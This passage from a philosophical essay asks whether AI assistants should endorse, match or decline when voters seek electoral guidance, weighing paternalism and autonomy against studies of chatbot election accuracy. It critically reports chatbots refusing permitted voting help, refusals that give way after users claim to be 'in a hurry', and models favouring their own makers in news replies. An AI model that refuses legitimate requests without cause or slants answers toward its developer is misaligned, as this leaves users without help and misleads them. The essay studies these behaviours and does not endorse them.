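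Even a reliable judgement is less useful if Ruth can't check it. An endorsement she can check could still help her, since she may be able to follow an argument that she couldn't have constructed, just as a reader can check a proof that took a mathematician years. But she can check only the reasons she sees, so the assistant would have to give its evidence and explain how it weighed the issues. Many perfectionists would insist on this anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a perfectionist idea of respect on which a state that favours one ideal must give citizens valid reasons for doing so.

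Company interests are harder for her to spot. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models then graded how favourable the replies were. Some scandals are worse than others and some models are kinder to everybody, so the researchers corrected for both. In simplified form:

partiality = (own model on own stories − own model on others' stories) − (other models on those same own stories − other models on others' stories)

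Suppose a company's model scores 0.50 on stories about its maker and 0.40 on stories about rivals, while other companies' models score 0.42 and 0.40 on the same stories. The first model's gap is 0.10 and the others' is 0.02, so its partiality is the difference, 0.08. The real figures were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect.

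These effects are mostly small, and for all four companies the newest model was the least partial, though it may also have been better at recognising a test. The study doesn't establish whether the companies intended the partiality. The researchers didn't ask about candidates, but one of their examples is similar. They showed DeepSeek V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether DeepSeek should face more regulation. The model said no and warned against "competitive panic". The researchers picked this reply because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, but a reasonable person might still agree with it. A user who saw only that reply couldn't have detected the partiality, which took thousands of replies to measure.

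If Party B promised strict rules for AI companies, Ruth would have good reason to distrust an assistant that recommended Party A. The case for endorsement therefore fails for most elections today. This conclusion rests on evidence about current assistants, so the case could succeed with better ones.

### Quong's objections and the perfectionist replies

Quong would object even if the judge were perfect. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, sets out Quong's objections and answers them. Quong calls an act paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's welfare and rests on a low opinion of her ability to do so herself. In one example, a woman expects her boyfriend to watch football instead of finishing a paper, so she offers him dinner at his favourite restaurant if he finishes it. Quong thinks a state that acts paternalistically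 treats its citizens like children and denies their equal standing.

Surprisingly, this definition mostly doesn't cover endorsement on request, because an assistant that names Party B for the sake of the climate isn't trying to improve Ruth's welfare. Declining so that she will do the work herself fits the definition exactly, because the developer withholds help for her own good, expecting her to be lazy. Coaching that she didn't ask for comes close to fitting it.

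Quong's objection about authority is that knowing how people should live doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Even if Ruth would live better by obeying the state, the state needs some further justification for imposing duties on her, such as a duty of justice she already owes others. An assistant can't impose duties, so this objection applies mainly to governments. A government that required every assistant to coach its users in civic virtue would have to answer it.

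Perfectionists reply that people make mistakes about the good life just as they do about justice, and that a state doesn't insult anyone by recognising this. They also point out that some valuable things are public goods, which even sensible people undersupply. Billingham uses Matthew Kramer's example of a government that funds a festival to build fellowship among citizens. A well-informed electorate may be another public good. One vote rarely decides an election, so Ruth has little to gain from a weekend of reading, although everyone benefits if voters are informed. An assistant can make the reading easier without assuming that she is incompetent.

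On authority, Raz holds that citizens already owe each other the conditions for an autonomous life, and that the state acts on this duty for them. Quong answers that a just distribution of resources would be enough and that any argument for doing more is paternalistic. Billingham notes that this repeats the earlier objection.

The most probing reply is that Quong's neutrality also relies on an ideal of the citizen. His account of disrespect draws on Rawls's view of people as able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Quong holds that laws must be justifiable to the citizens of an ideal liberal society, and perfectionists ask why those imagined citizens couldn't also agree that autonomy is worth promoting. Billingham finds nothing in Quong's book that rules this out.

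That is a fair criticism, but the two ideals aren't equally demanding. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview in 3:16 AM, Quong says that people can accept liberal institutions as a fair framework without holding a liberal view of how to live. Suppose Ruth's neighbour votes as her pastor advises and considers this humility. A neutral assistant can tell her what each party proposes and stop there. An assistant that kept coaching her to think for herself would be taking sides on how she should live, even if it never mentioned a party.

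### The two verdicts

| Response | If true ends matter most | If autonomy is part of a good life |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | Better than a bad endorsement, but wastes good information | Useful only if the voter then does the work |
| Balanced presentation | Right when reason can't rank the parties | Good, because it gives her options and reasons |
| Matching | Only as good as her priorities | Good once she has examined her priorities |
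| Endorsement | Best in principle, but today's assistants aren't good enough judges | Acceptable on request with full reasons, but a poor default |
| Coaching | Good if it leads to better votes | Best, if she wants it |

The entry for balanced presentation draws on Wall's limited principle of neutrality for perfectionists, under which the state should support two ideals even-handedly if they can't be ranked by reason. This principle may apply to the trade-off between Ruth's bakery and the climate, but not to the factual question of whether emissions warm the planet.

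A perfectionist and a neutralist could therefore write the same rule, though for different reasons. Under that rule, the assistant would by default name no favourite, correct false claims whoever makes them, and help the user compare the parties. The neutralist wants to be fair to every party's supporters. A perfectionist who values autonomy wants Ruth to exercise her own judgement, and one who cares about true ends doubts that the assistant's judgement is good enough. OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the 2025 version that Finke and Casper quote, forbid steering users partly because "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". A perfectionist could accept that reason at least as readily as a neutralist.

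They would disagree about changes to the rule. If assistants became demonstrably better judges than their users and company interests no longer affected the answers, the perfectionist who cares about true ends would want to allow endorsements, while the neutralist would not. If Ruth said she had thought enough and only wanted her match, the neutralist would let the assistant give it to her at once, but the perfectionist who values autonomy might want it to ask her one more question first.

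## Epistemic paternalism and withheld answers

An assistant that makes Ruth answer one more question before it names her match is managing how she thinks about her vote. A developer might say this is for her own good, because she will end up with better reasons. Philosophers have argued for decades about when anyone may do this to an adult without asking first.

### What judges keep from juries

Alvin Goldman named the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), with "epistemic" meaning related to knowledge and well-founded belief. He started from the ordinary idea that people should use all the evidence they have, and gather more when that takes almost no effort or expense. This seems to imply a norm for anyone who controls evidence, which *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* (2025) quotes from Goldman: if X is about to make up her mind on a question, and Y controls relevant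 evidence that Y could share with negligible effort or expense, then from a purely epistemic point of view Y should share all of it.

Courts routinely break this norm, and Goldman thinks they are often right to. Judges keep hearsay from juries, as well as details of a defendant's past crimes and testimony about his character. Some of this evidence is relevant, since a man who has committed three burglaries is probably more likely than most people to have committed another. But jurors may give his record far more weight than it deserves, so they may reach the truth more often if they never hear about it.

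Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) describes epistemic paternalism as interfering with someone's freedom to inquire as she sees fit, without consulting her, for her own epistemic good. A judge does this by excluding a criminal record from evidence. Ahlstrom-Vij defends the practice on the grounds that people are biased and overconfident, so advising them to be careful achieves little. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, mentions a health department that makes doctors use statistical prediction models because doctors tend to overrate their own diagnoses.

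If Ruth's assistant declines, it interferes with her much less than a judge interferes with a jury, because she can still open a newspaper, while jurors aren't allowed to look up the defendant. Still, the assistant could compare the parties for her in seconds, and by Goldman's norm it should. The developer also set the rule without consulting her. Whether declining is epistemic paternalism therefore depends mostly on the developer's reason for it.

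### Whose good a refusal serves

Gerald Dworkin (1971), in *Paternalism*, defined paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer exclusively to that person's own good. (He is not the Ronald Dworkin who wrote about liberal neutrality.) Stopping someone from harming other people is therefore not paternalistic, however unwelcome she finds it. A developer could have any of these reasons for making its assistant decline:

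| Reason for declining | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|
| Ruth would trust a poor match too much | Yes |
| Ruth would stop weighing the issues herself | Yes |
| The same mistake, repeated to many voters, could distort the election | No, it protects other people |
| A recommendation would be unfair to the other parties | No, it protects other people |
| The company fears bad publicity | No, it protects the company |
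| The assistant has no reliable answer | No, there is nothing to withhold |

Ruth gets the same refusal in every case, so she can't tell which reason is behind it, and most developers probably have several. Taken literally, Dworkin's word "exclusively" would let a company avoid the charge of paternalism by adding any public-spirited reason to a paternalistic one. A better test is whether the other reason would justify the refusal by itself. For example, concern about repeated mistakes can justify a ban on endorsements, but it can't easily justify refusing a match that the developer has checked against a published formula. A developer who refuses that too must have some further reason. Brazil's ban mixes the two kinds of reason, since it aims both to protect the voter's own decision and to keep the contest equal.

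Voting also fits the paternalist's argument less well than it first appears. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, asks why improving someone's beliefs would justify interference. If better beliefs matter because they improve the person's life, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and the developer has to weigh everything else that is good for Ruth, including her free evening. If better beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that entitles anyone to interfere with hers. For most beliefs the paternalist can give the first reason, since a patient with a false belief about a drug may poison herself. But Ruth's vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so a mistaken one does her very little harm. If many voters make the same mistake, they harm the whole country.

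So I think a developer should probably rely on the reasons that concern other people. They are more convincing, and they don't require the developer to claim that it knows better than Ruth how she should think.

### Balance for someone who wanted a name

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant her positions and how much each issue matters to her, then asks which party fits best. The assistant replies with 600 words on what every party proposes but doesn't say which one fits best. It has given her plenty of evidence but withheld the conclusion that follows from it, whereas Goldman's judge withholds evidence.

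American federal courts once barred expert witnesses from giving an opinion on the question the jury had to decide, for fear that jurors would adopt the expert's opinion instead of examining the facts. They dropped the general ban in 1975, though an expert still may not just tell jurors what verdict to return. A developer that withholds Ruth's match for fear that she will adopt it without examining the facts is being mildly paternalistic. It isn't paternalistic for the assistant to withhold the match because she never said how much climate matters to her, since it doesn't yet have the information to determine her match.

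Balance doesn't interfere with Ruth's inquiry when it comes with the answer. If the assistant says that Party A fits best and then gives the main case against Party A, Ruth has what she asked for and can skip the rest, though the addition may annoy her.

Matching and endorsement can also be paternalistic, though people rarely say so. An assistant would be withholding evidence for a voter's own good if it quietly left a lawful party out of the comparison because it expected the party's slogans to mislead her. It would be doing the same if she asked for a match and it shaded the result towards the party it thought she ought to prefer. A plain endorsement in reply to "Who would you vote for?" has none of the three marks of paternalism.

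### Two conditions for interfering

Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for justified interference. Under the burden-of-proof condition, the evidence must show that the interference is highly likely to improve people's beliefs, compared with the alternatives, without making anyone's worse. Under the alignment condition, the relevant non-epistemic reasons, such as fairness, must also favor interfering.

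Refusing to endorse a party does fairly well on alignment, because fairness to the parties and the danger of repeated mistakes both support it. Refusing to match voters with parties does worse, because Gemini's matches in the German experiment helped the least interested and least educated voters most. Withholding matches would widen the gap between these voters and others, which a democracy has reason to narrow.

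Some philosophers would add a condition about who is interfering. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* raises the objection that a paternalist needs to be in an unusually strong position to know what others should hear. Croce doubts that expertise is enough, since an expert on a subject may have little idea what a particular person needs in order to understand it. A judge hears lawyers argue about evidence before excluding it, and an appeal court can review the decision. The developer makes one rule for millions of conversations without hearing anyone argue Ruth's side.

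### Errors, and what voters do instead

The usual evidence for refusing is that assistants make mistakes about elections. In August 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Hendrix (2026) interviewed one of its authors, Lawrence Norden, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Half of the chatbots' replies contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Norden said many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

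The researchers didn't ask for voting advice, so these figures are weak evidence of how chatbots handle it. They posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories about rigged machines and fake ballots, and kept questioning the replies. The chatbots disputed the theories every time. They often praised the user's patriotism first, which Norden thinks makes a correction easier to accept. A chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would have made no factual errors, but it also wouldn't have corrected a user who believed that the machines were rigged.

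Other tests used questions closer to those voters ask. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study of seven chatbots that McQue reported for NPR. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used the developer interface, but the researchers said they had compared it with the website and found similar results. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok, the least accurate of four chatbots in a Forum AI study, made an error in nearly 52% of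 its answers about elections. Whether inaccuracy justifies refusing to answer may therefore depend on the assistant.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six chatbots on addresses in every American county. The chatbots left out the congressional district in 48% of the guides and got it wrong in 22% of the rest, or about 11% of all guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually gave no district, so withholding the answer lowered their error rates without teaching voters anything.

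For the burden-of-proof condition, what matters is where voters go instead. Let *a* be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, *g* the chance with a good alternative source, *h* the chance if the voter manages alone, and *s* the share of refused voters who go to the good source. A refusal improves beliefs on average only if:

*s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h* > *a*

In this example, a good voter guide is right 90% of the time and an unaided voter 50%, both invented figures. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, about as often as Gemini agreed with the formula in Germany, refusal helps only if more than half of the refused voters then use the guide. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, more than three quarters must use it. At 90%, refusal can't help.

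Nobody has measured *s*. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it is important to consider what voters would otherwise do, since most won't spend hours in the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have told them an internet search was better, but that AI tools had since become more accurate.

In the German results, refusing everyone would have spared about 12% of voters a match worse than their actual vote, and denied a better match to more than four times as many. This is a rough check based on a narrow measure, but the evidence is far from showing that refusal improves people's beliefs without making anyone's worse. On present evidence, refusing to match voters therefore fails Ahlstrom-Vij's test. Refusing to give plain voting facts fails it even more clearly when the assistant could link to the election office.

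### As assistants become more accurate

AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) found that all five leading models it tested in January 2024 did poorly, with about half of their answers inaccurate. By contrast, the States United Democracy Center found that between autumn 2025 and winter 2026 the rate of verifiable factual errors fell to zero, from 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. Other researchers found errors later in 2026, which shows that the results depend heavily on the questions. An incomplete list of candidates, for example, can be free of factual errors. Models are probably still making fewer mistakes over time.

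An assistant that refuses because its answers are inaccurate should do so only temporarily. When the Post told Amazon about its results, the company said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused the assistant's voter guides. The pause was sensible because it was limited to one function with a known fault and could end once the fault was fixed. A developer could also publish the accuracy its assistant must reach before it starts answering again. Without some threshold, a developer could use any remaining mistakes to justify refusing forever.

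An assistant can describe the platforms accurately and still not know how to weigh a closed bakery against a cut in emissions, so accuracy removes the objection to matching but not the objection to endorsement. A paternalist can also appeal to something other than accuracy. Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, thinks we should judge paternalistic interference by more than the number of true beliefs it produces, because some kinds of epistemic standing have a special value. Understanding is the obvious candidate. Ruth could receive an accurate match and not understand why it is right. But an assistant can explain the match, which helps her understand it better than silence would.

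### The insult in a refusal

Some philosophers would object to paternalistic refusals even if they worked. Quong, as the discussion of perfectionism explained, thinks paternalism rests on a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), argues that paternalism is insulting because one person substitutes her judgement for another's, on a matter that is properly the other's to decide, in the belief that her own is better. Her account covers omissions as well as actions. Few matters are more clearly Ruth's to decide than her own vote, so a developer that withholds her match because it doubts she can handle one fits this description well.

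Refusing to say how to vote looks more insulting given how readily chatbots answer medical questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports a test of chatbots on 250 medical questions. They refused only two, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments, and answered the rest confidently, with few caveats. A bad answer about cancer treatment can kill the person who asked. If developers were mainly trying to protect users from their own credulity, they would make assistants refuse far more medical questions than political ones. Ruth might reasonably conclude that the company trusts her to judge medical answers but not advice on how to vote.

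The company has a decent answer, provided that its reason isn't paternalistic. Unlike medical advice, voting advice involves rival parties with a claim to equal treatment, and one voter's mistake can affect who governs everyone else. Shiffrin's main example supports the idea that a refusal need not be paternalistic. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, and critics call that paternalistic towards the person who signed it. Shiffrin replies that a court need not think the signer foolish and may simply be unwilling to help someone exploit her. A company may likewise be unwilling to pick candidates for the public, without doubting Ruth's competence.

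Defenders of paternalism reply more boldly that a low opinion of people's judgement is sometimes accurate. In 2002 the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, which can't be true of most of them. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study seemed to be swayed by a slanted model even after they noticed the slant. Researchers in drug trials accept that they shouldn't know which patients got the real drug, and this isn't generally considered an insult to them.

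This is a good reason not to rely on Ruth to notice when an assistant leans. It is a much weaker reason for the assistant to refuse, because the people who write the refusal are as likely as she is to underrate their own biases, and because the drug researchers, unlike Ruth, agreed to the rule.

### A limit announced in advance

Perhaps Ruth could agree to this limit too. If an assistant said before the campaign that it would compare parties but never recommend one, and she chose it knowing this, the developer could fairly claim to have consulted her. She might even welcome the limit, as someone on a diet might ask a friend not to offer her cake.

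But being told about a rule isn't the same as agreeing to it. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* gives the example of a school curriculum, which independent parties set without seeking the students' approval. The students still know what is on it. A sentence in the terms of service puts Ruth in much the same position, particularly if every rival has the same rule. A setting she can switch on or off would be much closer to real consent.

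An assistant must also keep to the limits it announces. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center said that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". NPR tested five chatbots on races in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the claim that the user was "in a hurry", every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. None gave one to the independent, who cared most about the cost of living. The test was very small, and an independent is harder to match with candidates. Still, the other four chatbots kept refusing only the voter whose party affiliation gave her the least guidance. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers call these replies "leaky refusals".

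### Milder measures than refusing

A developer has little excuse for withholding an answer if it can protect Ruth's judgement another way. The simplest measure is a warning. Most of the voter guides in the Post's test had one, but often below a long and partly wrong reply, and Jevin West of the University of Washington told Schaul and Duncan that disclaimers have limited effect. A general warning can also make people distrust accurate information. A specific warning at the start, such as "I couldn't find Party B's current tax plan", lets Ruth know what to check. A link helps her check it, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes adding official-source links to ChatGPT's answers about voting requirements.

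An assistant could also state how confident it is. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, and there is reason to doubt that. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that chatbots were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer accurately, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Developers can test for this before an election. If an assistant reports 80% confidence in each of 1,000 matches and only 620 agree with the published formula, it is overconfident, and the developer should correct the figure or remove it. Ruth would probably find a plain statement of what would change the result more useful than a percentage.

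Asking Ruth a question avoids a mark of paternalism that a refusal carries, because it consults her. "Does climate matter more to you than immigration?" takes a few seconds to answer and supplies information the match lacks. Asking may also reduce errors. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that open-ended questions in the medical test drew significantly more highly problematic answers than expected. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of voting advice. Ruth should be able to skip the question, since an assistant that won't continue until she has reflected enough is being paternalistic again.

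Finally, the assistant could hold back at first and answer if Ruth asks again. Four of the five chatbots in NPR's test did roughly this, but they didn't tell the user that a second request would work, which favored people who were pushy or willing to invent a deadline. The assistant could make this fair by giving Ruth the comparison and adding, "I can also tell you which party fits your answers best, if you'd like."

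## Autonomy and following advice on a vote

Suppose Ruth accepts that offer, reads that Party A fits her best, and votes for it without looking at the comparison. People with different ideas of autonomy would disagree about whether she has used her freedom or given it away.

### Three ideas of autonomy

On one view, autonomy is freedom from interference, so Ruth is autonomous as long as nobody blocks, threatens or deceives her. An assistant may decline to answer, since she can ask elsewhere, but if it answers, she decides what kind of answer she gets, including an endorsement if she asks for one. Brazil's ban does badly by this standard because it stops a willing adviser from answering a voter who wants advice.

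Autonomy can also mean choosing by one's own values. A vegetarian who lets the waiter choose from the vegetarian menu still eats by her own principles. This idea supports matching but counts against giving an endorsement, even when Ruth asks for one, because the assistant's priorities would then decide her vote.

The most demanding idea of autonomy is choosing for reasons one understands. Ruth has to see why Party A is the better choice, so just naming the party isn't enough, even if the answer is accurate. This favours balanced presentation, or a match that comes with its reasoning. Declining supports this kind of autonomy well only if she then works through the question herself.

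These ideas can conflict within a single reply. An accurate match that Ruth never examines helps her vote by her values but doesn't help her understand the choice. A long comparison might teach her every argument, but she could still weigh the seven platforms badly and vote against her own priorities.

### What deference costs

Most of the philosophical debate about following other people's judgement concerns private morality. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether you may eat meat just because a friend tells you it is acceptable. Trusting the friend about whether animals suffer seems fine, but many philosophers find it odd to trust her bare verdict on whether eating them is wrong, even if she is usually right. That would be deference, which means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it, without grasping the reasons for it.

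Hills thinks deference can give someone moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a choice is right can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. Suppose an assistant tells Ruth only that Party A is the right choice, and the next morning Party A drops its tax cut. Ruth will have to ask again unless she understands the case for Party A well enough to work out whether it still holds.

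Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth.

She doesn't object to advice that people assess for themselves, and she accepts that those with poor judgement may do better to defer. She discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why. The women are applying a value Peter already holds, and a match does much the same for a voter who knows what she wants but can't tell which party offers it.

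David Enoch defends deference more strongly in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, we must minimise our risk of doing wrong, so deferring to a better judge can be a duty. Suppose Ruth gets hard moral questions right 60% of the time and a friend does so 80% of the time. If Ruth insists on her own judgement, she doubles her risk of doing wrong from 20% to 40%, and other people may suffer for it.

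Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deference, and he explains this partly by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement. A voter who supports a climate plan because an expert called it right may care only about being right, and lack the concern for flood victims that leads others to support it.

Hills and Enoch disagree less than it seems, since Hills describes what people lose by deferring and Enoch describes when deferring is worth that loss. Enoch's argument gives Ruth little reason to accept an assistant's endorsement, because nobody has shown that assistants judge the moral side of an election better than voters do. An adviser can also reduce the loss by giving reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony, unlike mainly deferential testimony, can be a source of moral understanding.

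People may not use the reasons an AI gives them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to an online buyer for $300. A chatbot recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. Sensible reasons moved people no further than a bare recommendation of similar length, while absurd reasons moved them away from the recommendation. Yet those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink.

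In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who had just seen the chatbot give poor advice on other questions were about as easily persuaded as people who had seen it give good advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough, then defer to it. Selling a laptop is different from voting, but the finding suggests that even when an assistant gives reasons for its recommendation, the user may not be choosing for those reasons.

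### Raz's test for following someone else

Raz's normal justification thesis offers a test for when it is reasonable to follow somebody else's judgement. As *The Service Conception* explains it, the test is whether a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following an authority's commands than by not following them. The authority's position therefore depends on serving her reasons rather than replacing them with its own.

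Raz's *The Problem of Authority* revisits this account and includes a further condition, usually called the independence condition, that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. A pharmacist's instructions about a dose meet this condition, but a matchmaker's choice of husband doesn't, even if the couples she matches are happier than most.

Ruth has no duty to obey an assistant, but she can still use Raz's test to decide whether to follow its advice. There is some evidence for matching, from the German experiment, but none for endorsement.

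The independence condition is harder to apply to a vote. If Ruth is choosing among nine unknown candidates for an obscure county office, finding the one who fits her views probably matters more to her than doing the search herself. But taking part in the decision is much of the point of having a vote when the question is how open her country should be to immigrants. The case for following advice is therefore stronger in minor races, where voters told NPR they used chatbots.

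Critics think Raz's thesis can't justify authority. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that it supplies reasons of the wrong kind. A financial adviser may know how Ruth should save, but that doesn't entitle him to order her to do it. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Like Quong's objection about authority, these objections matter less for advice that Ruth is free to ignore. But they block the inference from "the assistant knows better" to "the assistant should decide", which a developer might be tempted to make as models improve.

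### A vote compared with a medicine

Nobody thinks less of a patient who takes pills on her doctor's advice without understanding the chemistry. Hills discusses Julia Markovits's argument that such a patient acts for a good reason, since the doctor's advice is itself good evidence about what to take. It isn't obvious why following advice on a vote should be worse.

Medicine involves contested aims, as voting does, although the usual answer is that doctor and patient share an aim. An oncologist can tell a patient that chemotherapy would probably add four months to her life, but only the patient can decide whether four months are worth the sickness. Similarly, an economist can estimate how many small firms a tax would close and leave Ruth to decide whether the cut in emissions is worth it. In both cases, it seems fine to defer to the expert about the facts but doubtful to defer about how to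 value the outcome.

Voting differs more clearly because other people have to live with the result. *Political testimony* (2019) argues that relying on someone else's word about the question on the ballot conflicts with two democratic values. The first is that citizens should be able to justify their decisions to each other. If Ruth's neighbour asks why she voted to raise his taxes and she answers that her assistant told her to, she hasn't given him a reason they can discuss. The second is equal opportunity for political influence, which suffers if thousands of people vote as one adviser suggests. The article doesn't make the same objection to relying on experts for facts. It also accepts that other reasons can outweigh the reason to use one's own judgement, so a voter with 61 candidates to consider and one free evening may be justified in taking advice.

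Political experts also disagree more than doctors usually do about a common prescription. In *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, Lane argues that laypeople should suspend judgement when experts are widely split. He thinks that if experts are split on enough of the issues in an election, voters can't form the justified beliefs they need to vote well, and so have no duty to vote. That conclusion may be too strong for Ruth, who could still vote on her values. But if economists are split on whether Party B's tax plan would close small firms, an assistant that reports only one side makes her more confident than economists as a group are.

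### How much voters can be expected to know

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs explained why even sensible people learn little about politics, which he called rational ignorance. Suppose Ruth would be €2,000 better off under the better party, and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the election. Knowing which party is better is therefore worth at most €2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 to her financially, or a fiftieth of a cent. The time she would spend on an evening of reading is worth far more.

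The calculation changes if she cares about everybody else. Lane describes an argument by Zach Barnett that the small chance of deciding an election can be offset by the number of people it affects. If the better party would benefit each of ten million citizens by €100 on average, it would benefit them by €1 billion in total, and one ten-millionth of that is €100. However, as Lane points out, this assumes that she votes for the better party. If *p* is her chance of doing so, and a wrong vote does as much harm as a right one does good, then:

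expected benefit of her vote = (2*p* − 1) × €100

Her vote is worth €10 to the country at a *p* of 0.55 and €50 at 0.75. The public therefore gains if she becomes better informed, but she has only a few hours for it, so she needs shortcuts.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Californians who had faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the details, but knew which measures the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. They didn't have to trust the industry to use this information, because those who distrusted it could vote the other way.

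In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a newspaper article about California's election to recall its governor, Lupia writes that shortcuts work better when voters have competing endorsers and can easily see who is giving money to whom. An assistant's bare endorsement meets neither condition, because it comes from a single source whose interests are hard to see.

Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, argues that depending on other people in this way is normal. He drives without worrying because his mechanic says the car is fine, though he couldn't give the mechanic's reasons. Voters can likewise rely on parties, friends and opinion leaders, provided their recommendations are based on reasons that matter to the voter. He worries more that some people have better shortcuts than others. A dishwasher hears much less about law and policy at work than a manager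 does, so he has less idea of what to look up. Christiano would give workers more say in running their firms, for example through unions. An accurate assistant could also help, as the German results suggest.

Christiano also proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while legislators and officials find the means. In his 2008 book, which the blog post *values only voting* (2017) quotes, he gives citizens the task of "defining the aims the society is to pursue". He adds in the later article that citizens also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing those aims.

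Matching seems to fit this picture very well. Ruth states her aims and how much each one matters, and the assistant does the research she has no time for. If it shows her where Party A agrees with her, she also has some reason to be confident that a vote for A will serve those aims.

### Whether the aims are really hers

Matching usually compares policy positions, though, and people often support a policy as a means to something else. Ruth may want tighter immigration limits for their own sake, or because she expects them to lower rents. If her aim is lower rents, a party that would build more homes might serve it better, but she wouldn't learn this from a match based on her immigration position. The assistant could match her by aims instead, but it would then have to forecast rents under every party, and a forecast is much harder for her to check than a manifesto. A reasonable compromise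 is to give her the evidence on immigration and rents, then match parties to the positions she still holds.

This correction may change what she wants, and some would call that disrespectful. Christiano points out that people change their preferences as they inform themselves, and that we often hope they will. He also thinks democracy should be impartial between a wide range of values, which makes it hard to say who is better informed without judging their aims. *The Division of Democratic Labor* suggests a way to draw the line, which is to let citizens rely on experts for the factual beliefs they use in their own judgements about justice. On this view, an assistant can correct Ruth's belief about rents, but if she would want the limits whatever happened to rents, it should not try to change that preference.

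Ruth's priorities may also be less settled than a rating from 1 to 5 implies. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss voting advice application Smartvote, which found that seemingly small choices about questions, weights and distance measure substantially changed the recommendations. Suppose an assistant asks Ruth only about tax and immigration. Party A is closer to her on both, so it ranks first whatever weights she gives them, and she may never notice that climate was missing.

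Atkinson and Saproza see an advantage in chatbots because they can let the voter begin with her own issues, whereas the designers of a questionnaire decide in advance which issues count. But a chatbot's follow-up questions can still influence her. An assistant could guard against this by asking an open question first, then asking her to compare the issues in two different ways. If she ranks climate first in one and last in the other, it should tell her that her priorities don't yet point to a party.

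People may not choose parties by their values at all. Some philosophers defend following members of one's own party as a way to follow people who share one's values. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, replies that people's values are more often an effect of their party loyalty than its cause. If Ruth took her view of immigration from Party A's leaders, a match with Party A based on that view is hardly independent evidence that the party suits her.

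Hardly anybody has values that owe nothing to other people. Ruth learned hers from parents, friends and politicians, which is a problem for anyone who thinks autonomy requires such independence, but they can still be her own if she keeps them after thinking about them. An assistant can invite her to do that thinking, but it would be going much further if it gave her immigration view less weight because it suspected where the view came from.

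### What a voter owes other people

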